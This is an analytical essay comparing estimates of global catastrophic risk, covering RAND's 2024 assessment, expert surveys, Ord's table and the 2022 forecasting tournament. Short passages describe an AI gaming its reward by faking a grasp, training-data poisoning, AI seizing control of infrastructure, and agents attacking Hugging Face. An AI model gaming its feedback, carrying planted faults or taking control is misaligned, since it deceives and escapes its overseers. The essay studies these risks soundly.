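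The legal definition of a threat includes anything that may be severe enough to destroy critical infrastructure or cause its "systemic failure", whether or not it significantly harms civilisation. An AI error that brought down a country's power network might therefore qualify even if it killed far fewer than 10 million people.

### How RAND did the work

RAND runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security. For the assessment, 12 researchers split the threats among six teams, with three people covering supervolcanoes, two covering AI and one covering asteroids. The teams searched databases for unclassified research and summarised what they found. The conclusions therefore depend on what other researchers had already published, rather than on a panel's vote about which threat was worst. The conclusions don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion.

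Each team answered the same questions about its threat: what could cause a catastrophe, what harm would follow, how good the evidence was and what governments could do. The teams described deaths only by order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". Even that rough scale separates disasters that the British register groups in its top band.

Willis and colleagues also distinguish between how likely an outcome is and how well researchers understand it. They have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from past catastrophes, but low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate, not that the outcome is unlikely.

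### What the teams found

The teams reported likelihood in whatever form the research allowed, so their figures cover different periods. Where a team gave a natural rate, the third column below converts it to the 30-year period Congress asked about.

| Threat | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Chance within 30 years at that rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, city-sized damage | Every 100 years or so | 26% | Records of past impacts and observations of space |
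| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, country-sized damage | Every 100,000 years or so | 0.03% | As above |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres wide, global damage | Every 10 million years or so | 0.0003% | As above |
| Supereruption | Every 15,000 years or so | 0.2% | Clear that they occur, less clear when, where and with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to above 80% | No agreed rate | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
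| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | No yearly rate | Good near-term temperature predictions, poor knowledge of tipping points |
| Pandemic | No figure | None | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | None | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The figures for natural hazards are useful for planning. For example, supereruptions are more than 600 times as frequent as strikes by three-kilometre asteroids, although RAND knows of no credible way to prevent an eruption. The 26% for small asteroids is the chance of a strike anywhere on Earth, and most of the Earth's surface has no city on it, so the chance of a strike on a city is lower.

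The range for nuclear war is too wide to be much help. The nuclear chapter reprints some of the estimates behind such ranges. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a possible range of 0.3% to 3%. Over 30 years, that amounts to a 26% chance, with a range of 9% to 60%. The chapter also reprints forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, in which nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, put it at 0.83%. Hellman's estimate differs from these partly because it covers a different event, since a large nuclear war would not necessarily be a global catastrophe.

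Evidence can limit the range of plausible severity even when likelihood is this uncertain. The nuclear team considered an attack that hit every city of at least 10 million people with 50 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Under worst-case assumptions, the fires would send less than 165 million tonnes of soot high enough to affect the climate for years. The asteroid impact that caused a mass extinction 66 million years ago sent up between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes. The team concluded that a war with existing weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and perhaps billions indirectly, but probably wouldn't cause human extinction.

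Willis and colleagues think overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They expect the danger from volcanoes and asteroids to stay the same or fall, and the danger from the other four threats, including AI, to grow because of human activity. They say they can't tell how much AI risk will grow.

### The chart of evidence and geographic reach

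The report's main chart compares the threats by the scale of their consequences, from regional to global on the horizontal axis, and by the quality of the evidence for managing the risk, from low to high on the vertical axis. It does not use likelihood. Ovals represent particular scenarios. The researchers positioned and sized the ovals by judgement, so the distances between them have no exact meaning.

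AI has two ovals on the chart. One represents unaligned artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at a wide range of mental tasks but whose goals conflicted with theirs. The other represents AI's effects on existing risks, such as nuclear war. Separating them avoids a weakness of the World Economic Forum's single entry for AI. The chart also separates natural pandemics from deliberate ones, and a volcanic eruption's local damage from its effects on the world's atmosphere. In their summary table, however, the researchers give one verdict on the evidence for AI as a whole.

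The chart doesn't rank the threats, since two scenarios with global reach and poor evidence could appear side by side even if one had a 10% chance of happening and the other a one-in-a-million chance. The researchers use it to decide what kind of response suits each threat. They want governments to write plans for threats with adequate evidence, fund research where it could reduce the uncertainty, and make adaptable plans where research can't settle the matter.

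The measures the researchers list for AI focus on prevention. These include making systems safe and trustworthy, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, being able to undo changes that go wrong, and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. The researchers mark response and recovery "not applicable" because they consider the possible disasters too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic if AI mostly makes other disasters worse, since food stockpiles and faster vaccine development would help after a nuclear war or pandemic whether or not AI had contributed to it.

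### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues think AI does most of its harm by influencing human decisions or taking them over, which makes existing dangers worse. They compare it to fuel poured on a fire. In their view, it does no physical damage itself, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon.

Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or an AI system in an important role could cause one by pursuing the wrong goal. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train systems on a substitute. The report describes a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. AI systems can also fail in conditions unlike those they trained on, and attackers can corrupt them.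 Researchers have corrupted systems by tampering with only 0.1% of the training data. Since even a system's developers often can't explain its decisions, they may not notice such faults until people are relying on it.

The researchers consider a launch that no human intended the least likely way for AI to cause nuclear war. They think it much more likely that an AI system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would order retaliation. A government might also start a war deliberately because it trusted AI too much to locate all of its enemy's weapons. AI unconnected to nuclear weapons could also raise the danger, for example if armies used it to deceive each other and lost what trust they had.

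For pandemics, the main worry is that AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. The report cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and the model proposed new molecules for chemical weapons. That is weak evidence about pandemics, because a poison doesn't spread from person to person. The report also cites a study in which a language model suggested a cover story for obtaining a pandemic agent. But the researchers stress that information isn't enough, since an attacker would still need the equipment and skill to make the pathogen.

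AI could harm or help the environment. A system that maximises crop yields might speed up deforestation if its objective doesn't account for the value of forests. Training AI also uses energy, and the report cites an estimate that training one model produced as much carbon dioxide as about 55 people do in a year. Better information from AI could, however, help people waste and pollute less.

The researchers also describe slower dangers to economies and infrastructure. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of faulty software. They think the risk of AI turning such failures into a global catastrophe will depend more on how fragile and connected the affected systems are than on AI's own abilities. They also discuss the possibility that AI takes over and disempowers people. But they found "inadequate evidence" that AI's effects on the other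 threats would lead to a global catastrophe within the period they studied.

A threat that amplifies others can still matter more than one that acts alone. If Hellman's estimate of 1% a year is right and AI raises the risk to 1.5%, the chance of a large nuclear war within 30 years would rise from 26% to 36%. That ten-point increase is about 50 times the chance of a supereruption in the same period. The 1.5% is invented to illustrate why AI could belong near the top of a list of threats even if it never killed anyone directly.

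The view of AI as an amplifier of other risks fits loss of control less well. If an AI system with its own goals took control of factories, money or weapons, calling it an amplifier of an older risk would hide the fact that the system itself was the main cause. Measures against that older risk might not help much either. Shelters and arms control could reduce the harm from a war that AI made more likely, but they wouldn't return control of an economy to people.

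### Why RAND avoided probabilities

Willis and colleagues object to comparing the threats by expected loss, though they acknowledge that some readers will expect it. One reason is that the evidence is limited. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. The researchers would have low confidence in any probability estimate for the newest and least understood threats.

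RAND's researchers would be reluctant to compare the threats this way even with somewhat better numbers. Volcanoes and asteroids are natural and very rare. People have lived with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades or centuries, but those dangers are changing. AI risk arises from people pursuing a useful technology. Putting all six on one scale would, in the researchers' words, "submerge more information than it would reveal".

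They prefer what some researchers call a storyline, an account of how a disaster would unfold step by step. Their example is a severe solar storm, which could damage electricity grids. A government could harden the equipment, switch off the grid when a warning came, stockpile spare transformers, or store enough food to last until engineers restored the power. Planners can identify these options without knowing how likely the storm is. The storyline also shows which steps scientists understand well and which they are guessing at, and planners can test a proposed measure against several versions of it.

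The researchers think this approach suits the way people respond to danger, because a description of an event holds attention better than a percentage. It should also produce measures that work in many circumstances, which is useful if any single estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The argument depends partly on what a probability is. Willis and colleagues write that the true probability of nuclear war is "not knowable". That is reasonable if a probability is a fact about the world, like the rate at which asteroids hit the Earth. Many forecasters instead treat probability as a degree of belief, which a person can state, defend and revise without knowing a true value. On that view, a planner who declines to give a number still has a belief about how likely the event is, and leaving it unstated prevents others from checking it.

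### What planners gain and lose

Planners avoid false precision by not giving a number. If the department had published a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, officials might have repeated the figure for years without mentioning how little evidence supported it. A storyline is also more useful to an engineer or a hospital manager than a percentage.

Rating risks with words such as "low" and "high" hides disagreements. In the climate chapter, the researchers find a low probability that the warming now projected for 2050 or 2100 threatens civilisation worldwide. In the AI chapter, they write that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, and that this likelihood "seems high as it is". Both statements might be true, because environmental damage includes more than warming and the thresholds for severity may differ. With numerical probabilities, readers could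 tell whether the chapters conflict.

RAND also applies its caution unevenly. The nuclear chapter has a table of published forecasts for catastrophe and extinction, including those from the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI chapter has no such table, although the institute's forecasting exercise also produced figures for AI. The nuclear chapter quotes a warning that past examples are too rare to support much of an estimate, so a lack of past cases can't fully explain the difference. A better defence is that researchers understand the effects of nuclear weapons far better than those of future AI, so forecasters of nuclear risk at least know what they are estimating.

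Budgets are the harder problem, because a government that splits money between AI safety and volcano monitoring implicitly compares the two risks. It can make that comparison without a precise estimate for AI by asking how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a supereruption has a 0.2% chance of happening over 30 years and would kill a billion people, and a programme could halve those deaths. That programme would save 1 million expected lives. Suppose an AI catastrophe would also kill a billion people, and a programme of the same cost could cut its probability by a tenth. The AI programme would save more expected lives if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 1% over the same 30 years.

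Officials would then only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 1%, which is easier than choosing between 3% and 4%. They might still disagree, but they would know on what point. The method also works with RAND's storylines, because these help people judge how much a programme would achieve.

Congress's request is another reason to include the numbers. Congress allowed that estimates for individual threats might be infeasible, but made no such exception for the total risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues don't list that total among the tasks they say they took on. It would have been the least reliable number in the report, since it depends on every uncertain threat at once. Leaving it out was therefore defensible, but Congress still lacks an answer to the broadest question it asked.

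Soon after the report's release, Roger Pielke called it an "excellent starting point." He argued that people know less than they should about new and extraordinary dangers, and that coping with the future depends on preparing for them. He also took the report to mean that the greatest risks may not be the ones that get the most attention. The evidence on severity partly supports this, because the report describes far more deaths from nuclear war than from any likely amount of warming. But deciding which risks are greatest also requires judging how likely they are, and the report leaves much of that to the reader.

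### The Act since 2024

Congress wanted the first assessment by 23 December 2023. According to Pielke, the department published it about ten months late, at the end of October 2024. RAND announced it to policymakers in a newsletter of 31 October, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

The U.S. Code next requires the department to add a civilian-protection strategy to federal emergency plans. The strategy must assume that disasters have disabled several levels of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise can't help much. It must also cover people's basic needs and encourage them to rely less on government relief.

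FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding it to the plans, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the section that requires the strategy sets no deadline for finishing it, so any delay in finishing it also delays the later steps.

In April 2026, the law still required the department to assess the risks, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Report required*. The department must repeat the assessment every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. That is a long interval for AI, though not for volcanoes, whose danger barely changes in a century. The 2024 report, for example, predates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The law doesn't prevent the department from reporting early.

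## Probability estimates by existential-risk researchers

RAND's researchers would not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but specialists in existential risk often do. Three well-known sets of estimates cover many threats: a 2008 conference survey, a 2015 foundation report, and a table that the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020. AI ranks joint first in the survey and first in Ord's table. In the foundation's report, it could rank first or last.

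### The 2008 Oxford survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of harm. They were mainly academics, but Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many of them answered. These were the median estimates:

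| Threat | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
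| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Superintelligent AI means AI far more capable than people, and nanotechnology here means manufacturing at the scale of molecules. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause was 19%.

Respondents ranked AI seventh of eight threats as a likely cause of a million deaths, but joint first as a cause of extinction. Largely the same people answered both questions about the same period, so the difference must come from the outcome they were judging. They gave AI the same 5% chance of killing a billion people as of killing everyone, which suggests that they expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors. They gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing a million people by 2100, but only a one in 2,000 chance of causing extinction. COVID-19 has since killed more than a million people, which is consistent with the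 60% forecast but is very little evidence of how good the extinction estimates are.

The survey's list of risks did not include climate change, so the results can't show whether respondents would have ranked it above or below AI. Several respondents suggested it when Sandberg and Bostrom asked what was missing.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank to mean zero. If 40 people gave an estimate for AI and another 20 left the question blank to mean zero, the true median would be near the lower quartile of the 40 estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability when someone spells out the ways it could happen.

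### The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report

The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015) was written mainly by Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University. They searched the academic literature for threats that could have an "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They kept only threats that people could do something about, and compared their list with the priorities of leading organisations. In January 2014 they held a workshop with risk researchers in Oxford and another with financial experts in London. The experts removed no risks from the list and added one, the collapse of the global economic and political system.

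The workshops helped decide which threats to include, but the probabilities came from others' existing estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong call their figures placeholders, which they hoped better methods would later replace. For most threats, they give both the chance of an infinite impact and the chance of reaching the "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. For pandemics, they have in mind a disease that kills at least two billion people.

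| Threat | Infinite threshold within 100 years | Infinite impact within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
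| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate |

The two remaining threats, global system collapse and bad global governance, have no figures at all.

AI is the only threat given a range, and the range is so wide that it does little to settle AI's rank. At zero, AI would rank last. For infinite impact, it would rank first at anything above 0.1%, which is 99% of the range. At the threshold, it would need more than 5% to rank first, because climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and unknown consequences are each estimated at 5%. Pamlin and Armstrong give AI the same range at both levels because most experts they drew on assumed that an AI capable of crossing the threshold could also cause an infinite impact.

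The researchers acknowledged that the evidence was weak. They wrote that less is known about AI than about any of the other risks, and that the only estimates came from a small group that included many people with a passion for the subject. The AI row therefore reports opinion, while the asteroid row is based on astronomers' calculations.

Pamlin and Armstrong put the probability of a pandemic at 5% at the threshold and 0.0001% for infinite impact, which is 50,000 times lower. They explain that disease leaves buildings, power stations and ecosystems intact, so survivors could recover more easily than after a nuclear war. This is plausible, but ranking pandemics below asteroids for this reason depends on a judgement about recovery from a disaster nobody has experienced.

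The Global Challenges Foundation still publishes on the subject. Its *Global catastrophic risks 2026* (2026) lists "AI in military decision-making" as one of five risks, a much narrower topic than an AI that escapes human control.

### Ord's table in *The Precipice*

Ord analysed the main threats in his book *The Precipice*, then gave his own judgement of how likely each was to cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. His definition includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential-risk estimates, recorded Ord's figures. They appear here beside the earlier ones:

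| Threat | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | 2015 report: infinite impact within 100 years | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | Not asked | 0.01% (200 years) | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Supervolcano | Not asked | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
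| Asteroid or comet | Not asked | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
| All threats | 19% | No estimate | About 17% |

Ord expressed most of these estimates as simple fractions, such as one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in six for the total. He put the risk from other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology, at 2%. He meant the numbers only to show the right order of magnitude and told readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise.

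By that standard, Ord's table gives much stronger support for ranking AI above natural hazards than for ranking it first overall. If his figure for AI were 100 times too high, AI would still be ten times as dangerous as supervolcanoes. But his figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ by only about a factor of three, which is less than one order of magnitude.

The figures also leave out some of the ways one threat can worsen another. In an interview, Ord guessed that total existential risk would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points if climate change stopped being a problem. The top of that range is ten times his estimate of the existential risk that climate change poses directly. He reasoned that countries would have fewer reasons to quarrel, and that people who work on climate change could turn to other dangers.

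### Where the estimates agree

The three sets of figures differ widely on some threats. The highest estimate is 300 times the lowest for an engineered pandemic and 200 times the lowest for nuclear war. Definitions explain part of the difference, since extinction, infinite impact and existential catastrophe are not quite the same. Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is also more than 300 times the foundation's, although both could draw on the same geological record.

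The estimates agree closely on asteroids, as they should when the data are good. They also look fairly consistent on AI, even though there is almost no data. The 2008 median and Ord's estimate differ only by a factor of two, and both fall within the foundation's range.

One likely reason the estimates are similar is that they came from the same small community. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the 2008 survey, and Armstrong worked there when he co-wrote the 2015 report, whose acknowledgements include Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom, who also worked there. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates and discussed them at length. Three similar figures from such a group are much weaker evidence than three from researchers who had never met.

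Even this community disagrees more than the table suggests. Aird also recorded these estimates:

- The philosopher William MacAskill put total existential risk this century at 1%, a tenth of Ord's figure for AI alone.
- Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%.
- Armstrong, in a 2014 interview, put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half. It isn't clear exactly what he was estimating, but the figure is well above the top of the range in the report he co-wrote a year later.
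- Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, estimated that failure to make AI systems pursue the right goals reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

Christiano also said that he would give different numbers if asked again. Even one person's published estimates may therefore be unstable, and a threefold gap between two threats could disappear within a week.

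### Why AI ranks lower in short-term surveys

AI ranked 30th of 33 risks for severity over two years in the World Economic Forum's latest survey. That result is compatible with Ord's 10% estimate, because a 10% chance over a century would be about 0.2% over two years if the danger were the same every year. The two-year figure would be even smaller for anyone who thought in 2020 that dangerous AI was decades away.

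Pamlin and Armstrong found a similar problem in insurance. Under one reading of the rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 199 in 200 chance of surviving the next year. They pointed out that this would exclude many of their 12 risks. At a constant yearly rate, even the top of their range for AI is about one in 950 per year, so an insurer could follow the rule without ever preparing for the risk from AI.

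The outcome being estimated matters at least as much as the time period. A question about extinction excludes job losses, fraud, fake videos and nearly all the harm that people expect from extreme weather.

But the respondents also come from different groups, and asking the Forum's network about a longer period wouldn't make it answer like the attendees of the Oxford conference. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes usually already think the subject is worth their time. Randomly chosen scientists might have given lower figures for AI in 2008 if asked the same questions, but nobody can separate this effect from the others because the surveys differed in all three respects.

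### Criticism of the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. That included every source on AI. They rated each method informally on several qualities:

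| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Averaging experts' opinions | Medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High |

Beard and colleagues published their paper online in December 2019, before Ord's book appeared, so they did not assess his table. The table fits their description of earlier estimates in which an author presents a good deal of evidence and then gives a probability without a specific method for deriving it from that evidence. They also observed that journalists and policymakers often receive such estimates well when a prominent academic makes them, and that people seem to accept one well-known person's judgement more readily than a group's.

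They objected that in surveys like the 2008 one, people who answer at a conference may influence one another, which defeats the purpose of asking many of them. They also noted that medians can be inconsistent. For example, multiplying a group's median chance that someone builds superintelligent AI by its median chance that such an AI would kill everyone may not produce its median chance of extinction from AI. They acknowledged that Sandberg and Bostrom had been open about such limits.

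Beard and colleagues criticised the 2015 report for lacking a transparent method of estimating its probabilities. They suggested that any update should use the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. They wanted something similar for AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm. Such a method would at least show why one expert chose 1% and another 50%, though it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

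Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same formal model. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the danger from research that makes influenza viruses easier to transmit. Both used a simple model that multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but the results differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Estimates from a model of AI risk could differ as widely if researchers disagreed about the inputs, but others could then see which input caused the gap.

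Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that researchers can't quantify the probability of a catastrophe without accounting for its severity. The foundation's two figures for pandemics show how much this can matter. Baum also thought that better analysis would require large investments. In their response, Beard and colleagues accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but said the field could easily improve on both. They are more convincing on that point, because writing down one's reasoning takes very little effort. Baum's point about investment applies more to elaborate models and repeated rounds of expert discussion.

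### A much lower estimate for AI

James Fodor challenged Ord's figures in a 2020 review of *The Precipice*. Aird recorded Fodor's estimates as 0.05% for an existential catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals, and 0.0002% for extinction from an engineered pandemic, both over 100 years. The first is 200 times lower than Ord's figure and the second about 15,000 times lower. Fodor's estimates do not cover exactly the same events as Ord's, since Fodor considered only one route to disaster from AI, and only extinction for pandemics.

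Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. He thought nobody had enough information for a sensible estimate and gave his own mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. The AI researcher Rohin Shah criticised some of the inputs to Fodor's AI estimate and offered much higher ones. Will Bradshaw criticised the inputs to the pandemic estimate.

Fodor gave AI a lower probability than Ord did but still considered it far more dangerous than engineered pandemics. If his 0.05% replaced Ord's figure for AI and Ord's other estimates stayed the same, AI would fall below nuclear war and climate change, which are both at 0.1%. The case for ranking AI above those two threats therefore depends on Ord's AI estimate being roughly right, and the evidence behind it is too thin to rule out an error that large.

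### Surveys of AI researchers

One way to address the small size of the existential-risk research community is to survey people who build AI. In a 2017 survey, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" on humanity. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5%.

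The 5% estimate matches the 2008 survey but comes from a different and much broader group, which makes it harder to dismiss concern about extinction from AI as peculiar to people who study catastrophes. Beard and colleagues singled out this survey for its care over participants, statistics and uncertainty. Still, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and people who publish at those conferences represent machine learning better than AI as a whole. Small changes in wording also produced inconsistent answers about when advanced AI would arrive, which is a reason to doubt the precision of the 5%.

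The survey can't be used to rank AI against other threats because it covered no others. An estimate of 5% would put AI first among the foundation's figures for infinite impact, at 50 times the next-highest figure. Among the foundation's threshold figures, it would tie AI with climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and unknown consequences.

The machine-learning researchers' 5% estimate for AI cannot safely be compared with the Oxford respondents' estimates for other threats, because the researchers gave no deadline for the bad outcome, while the Oxford respondents were estimating events before 2100. People who give a high probability to one danger may also give high probabilities to others. If the researchers had put the chance of an equally bad pandemic at 10%, they would have ranked AI below pandemics. Ranking the threats requires asking the same people the same questions about each one,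 as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 tournament.

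## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of several global disasters and debate their answers. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast well over a few years hold different views about the long run.

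### How the tournament worked

Participants debated 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated again before their members submitted new forecasts. Participants forecast individually throughout, and each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. The tournament had four stages, and the medians for AI and nuclear weapons come from the last one.

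The Institute paid for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2030, and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. For questions with later dates, it rewarded people based on how well they predicted one another's forecasts.

In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the results, suggests that probably nothing in recorded history qualifies. The Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000, so it would count even if a few people survived on a remote island.

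The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The Institute recruited them by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. The 14 experts on biological risk included eight graduate students and one professor. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to existential risk. As with the 2008 Oxford survey, people who already worried about extinction were more likely to take part.

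### What each group predicted

The Institute published its results in July 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the totals for all causes, and three companion articles cover the separate threats. Rose Hadshar wrote the one on AI with the Institute. The others are the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and an article by Bridget Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* These are the median probabilities by 2100:

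| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but the experts put the probability at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.38%. Both figures are well below Ord's 10%, though his estimate also covers outcomes other than extinction.

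Experts rank AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 12%, ahead of nuclear weapons at 8%. Superforecasters rank nuclear weapons first, at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI.

The experts' ranking is less certain than the superforecasters' because different specialists judged each threat. About 30 AI experts judged AI, 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons, and seven biologists and other biorisk specialists judged pathogens. If specialists tend to exaggerate or play down the danger they study, that could change the order. This seems to matter little for nuclear catastrophe, since the 45 experts from other fields gave the same median as the nuclear specialists, 8%. For nuclear extinction, however, experts from other fields gave 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear specialists' figure.

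The small samples also make the ranking of nuclear weapons and disease uncertain. Williams writes that every group of experts considered biological risk the least likely of the three human-made threats to cause extinction. The specialists' medians don't support this, because the biorisk experts' 1% for engineered pathogens is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons. But one of these medians comes from seven people and the other from 13.

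The pathogen forecasts also came from a different procedure. The organisers feared that a debate about how to kill a tenth of humanity with a disease might produce dangerous ideas, so they left those questions out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it, without written explanations. Climate change, which led the United Nations' list, is missing from the ranking. The Institute asked about temperatures and green technology but not about the chance of a climate catastrophe, so the results can't show whether AI would rank above it.

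Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. A participant's AI estimate therefore partly reflects their general view of how fragile humanity is, and comparing it with their other estimates removes some of that effect.

### Why the order changes

AI ranks higher for extinction than for catastrophe because forecasters expected an AI disaster to be harder to survive. Dividing the superforecasters' median extinction estimate by their median catastrophe estimate suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with only about 2% of nuclear ones. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but the difference is large.

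Teams recorded arguments for why AI might be more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. A nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and few governments would aim weapons at the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. An AI system with a reason to kill people might look for the survivors. Some participants replied that it would have little reason to make the effort to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves.

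The groups' disagreement about nuclear war is also larger for more severe outcomes. Nuclear experts gave a catastrophe twice the probability that superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times the probability. The Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about "nuclear winter", the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, than about whether a nuclear war will happen. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Several suspected that campaigners for arms control had written much of the research on nuclear winter.

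The date matters as well. For catastrophe, the medians develop like this:

| By the end of | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear: superforecasters | AI: experts | Nuclear: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |

Both groups rated nuclear catastrophe more likely than AI catastrophe by 2030, but the experts reversed that order for 2050. The superforecasters kept nuclear catastrophe ahead at every date, though the ratio fell from 50 times as likely to less than twice as likely as the forecasts extended further into the future. The RAND assessment reprints the superforecasters' nuclear figure for 2050 as 0.83%, but the Institute gives 1.83%.

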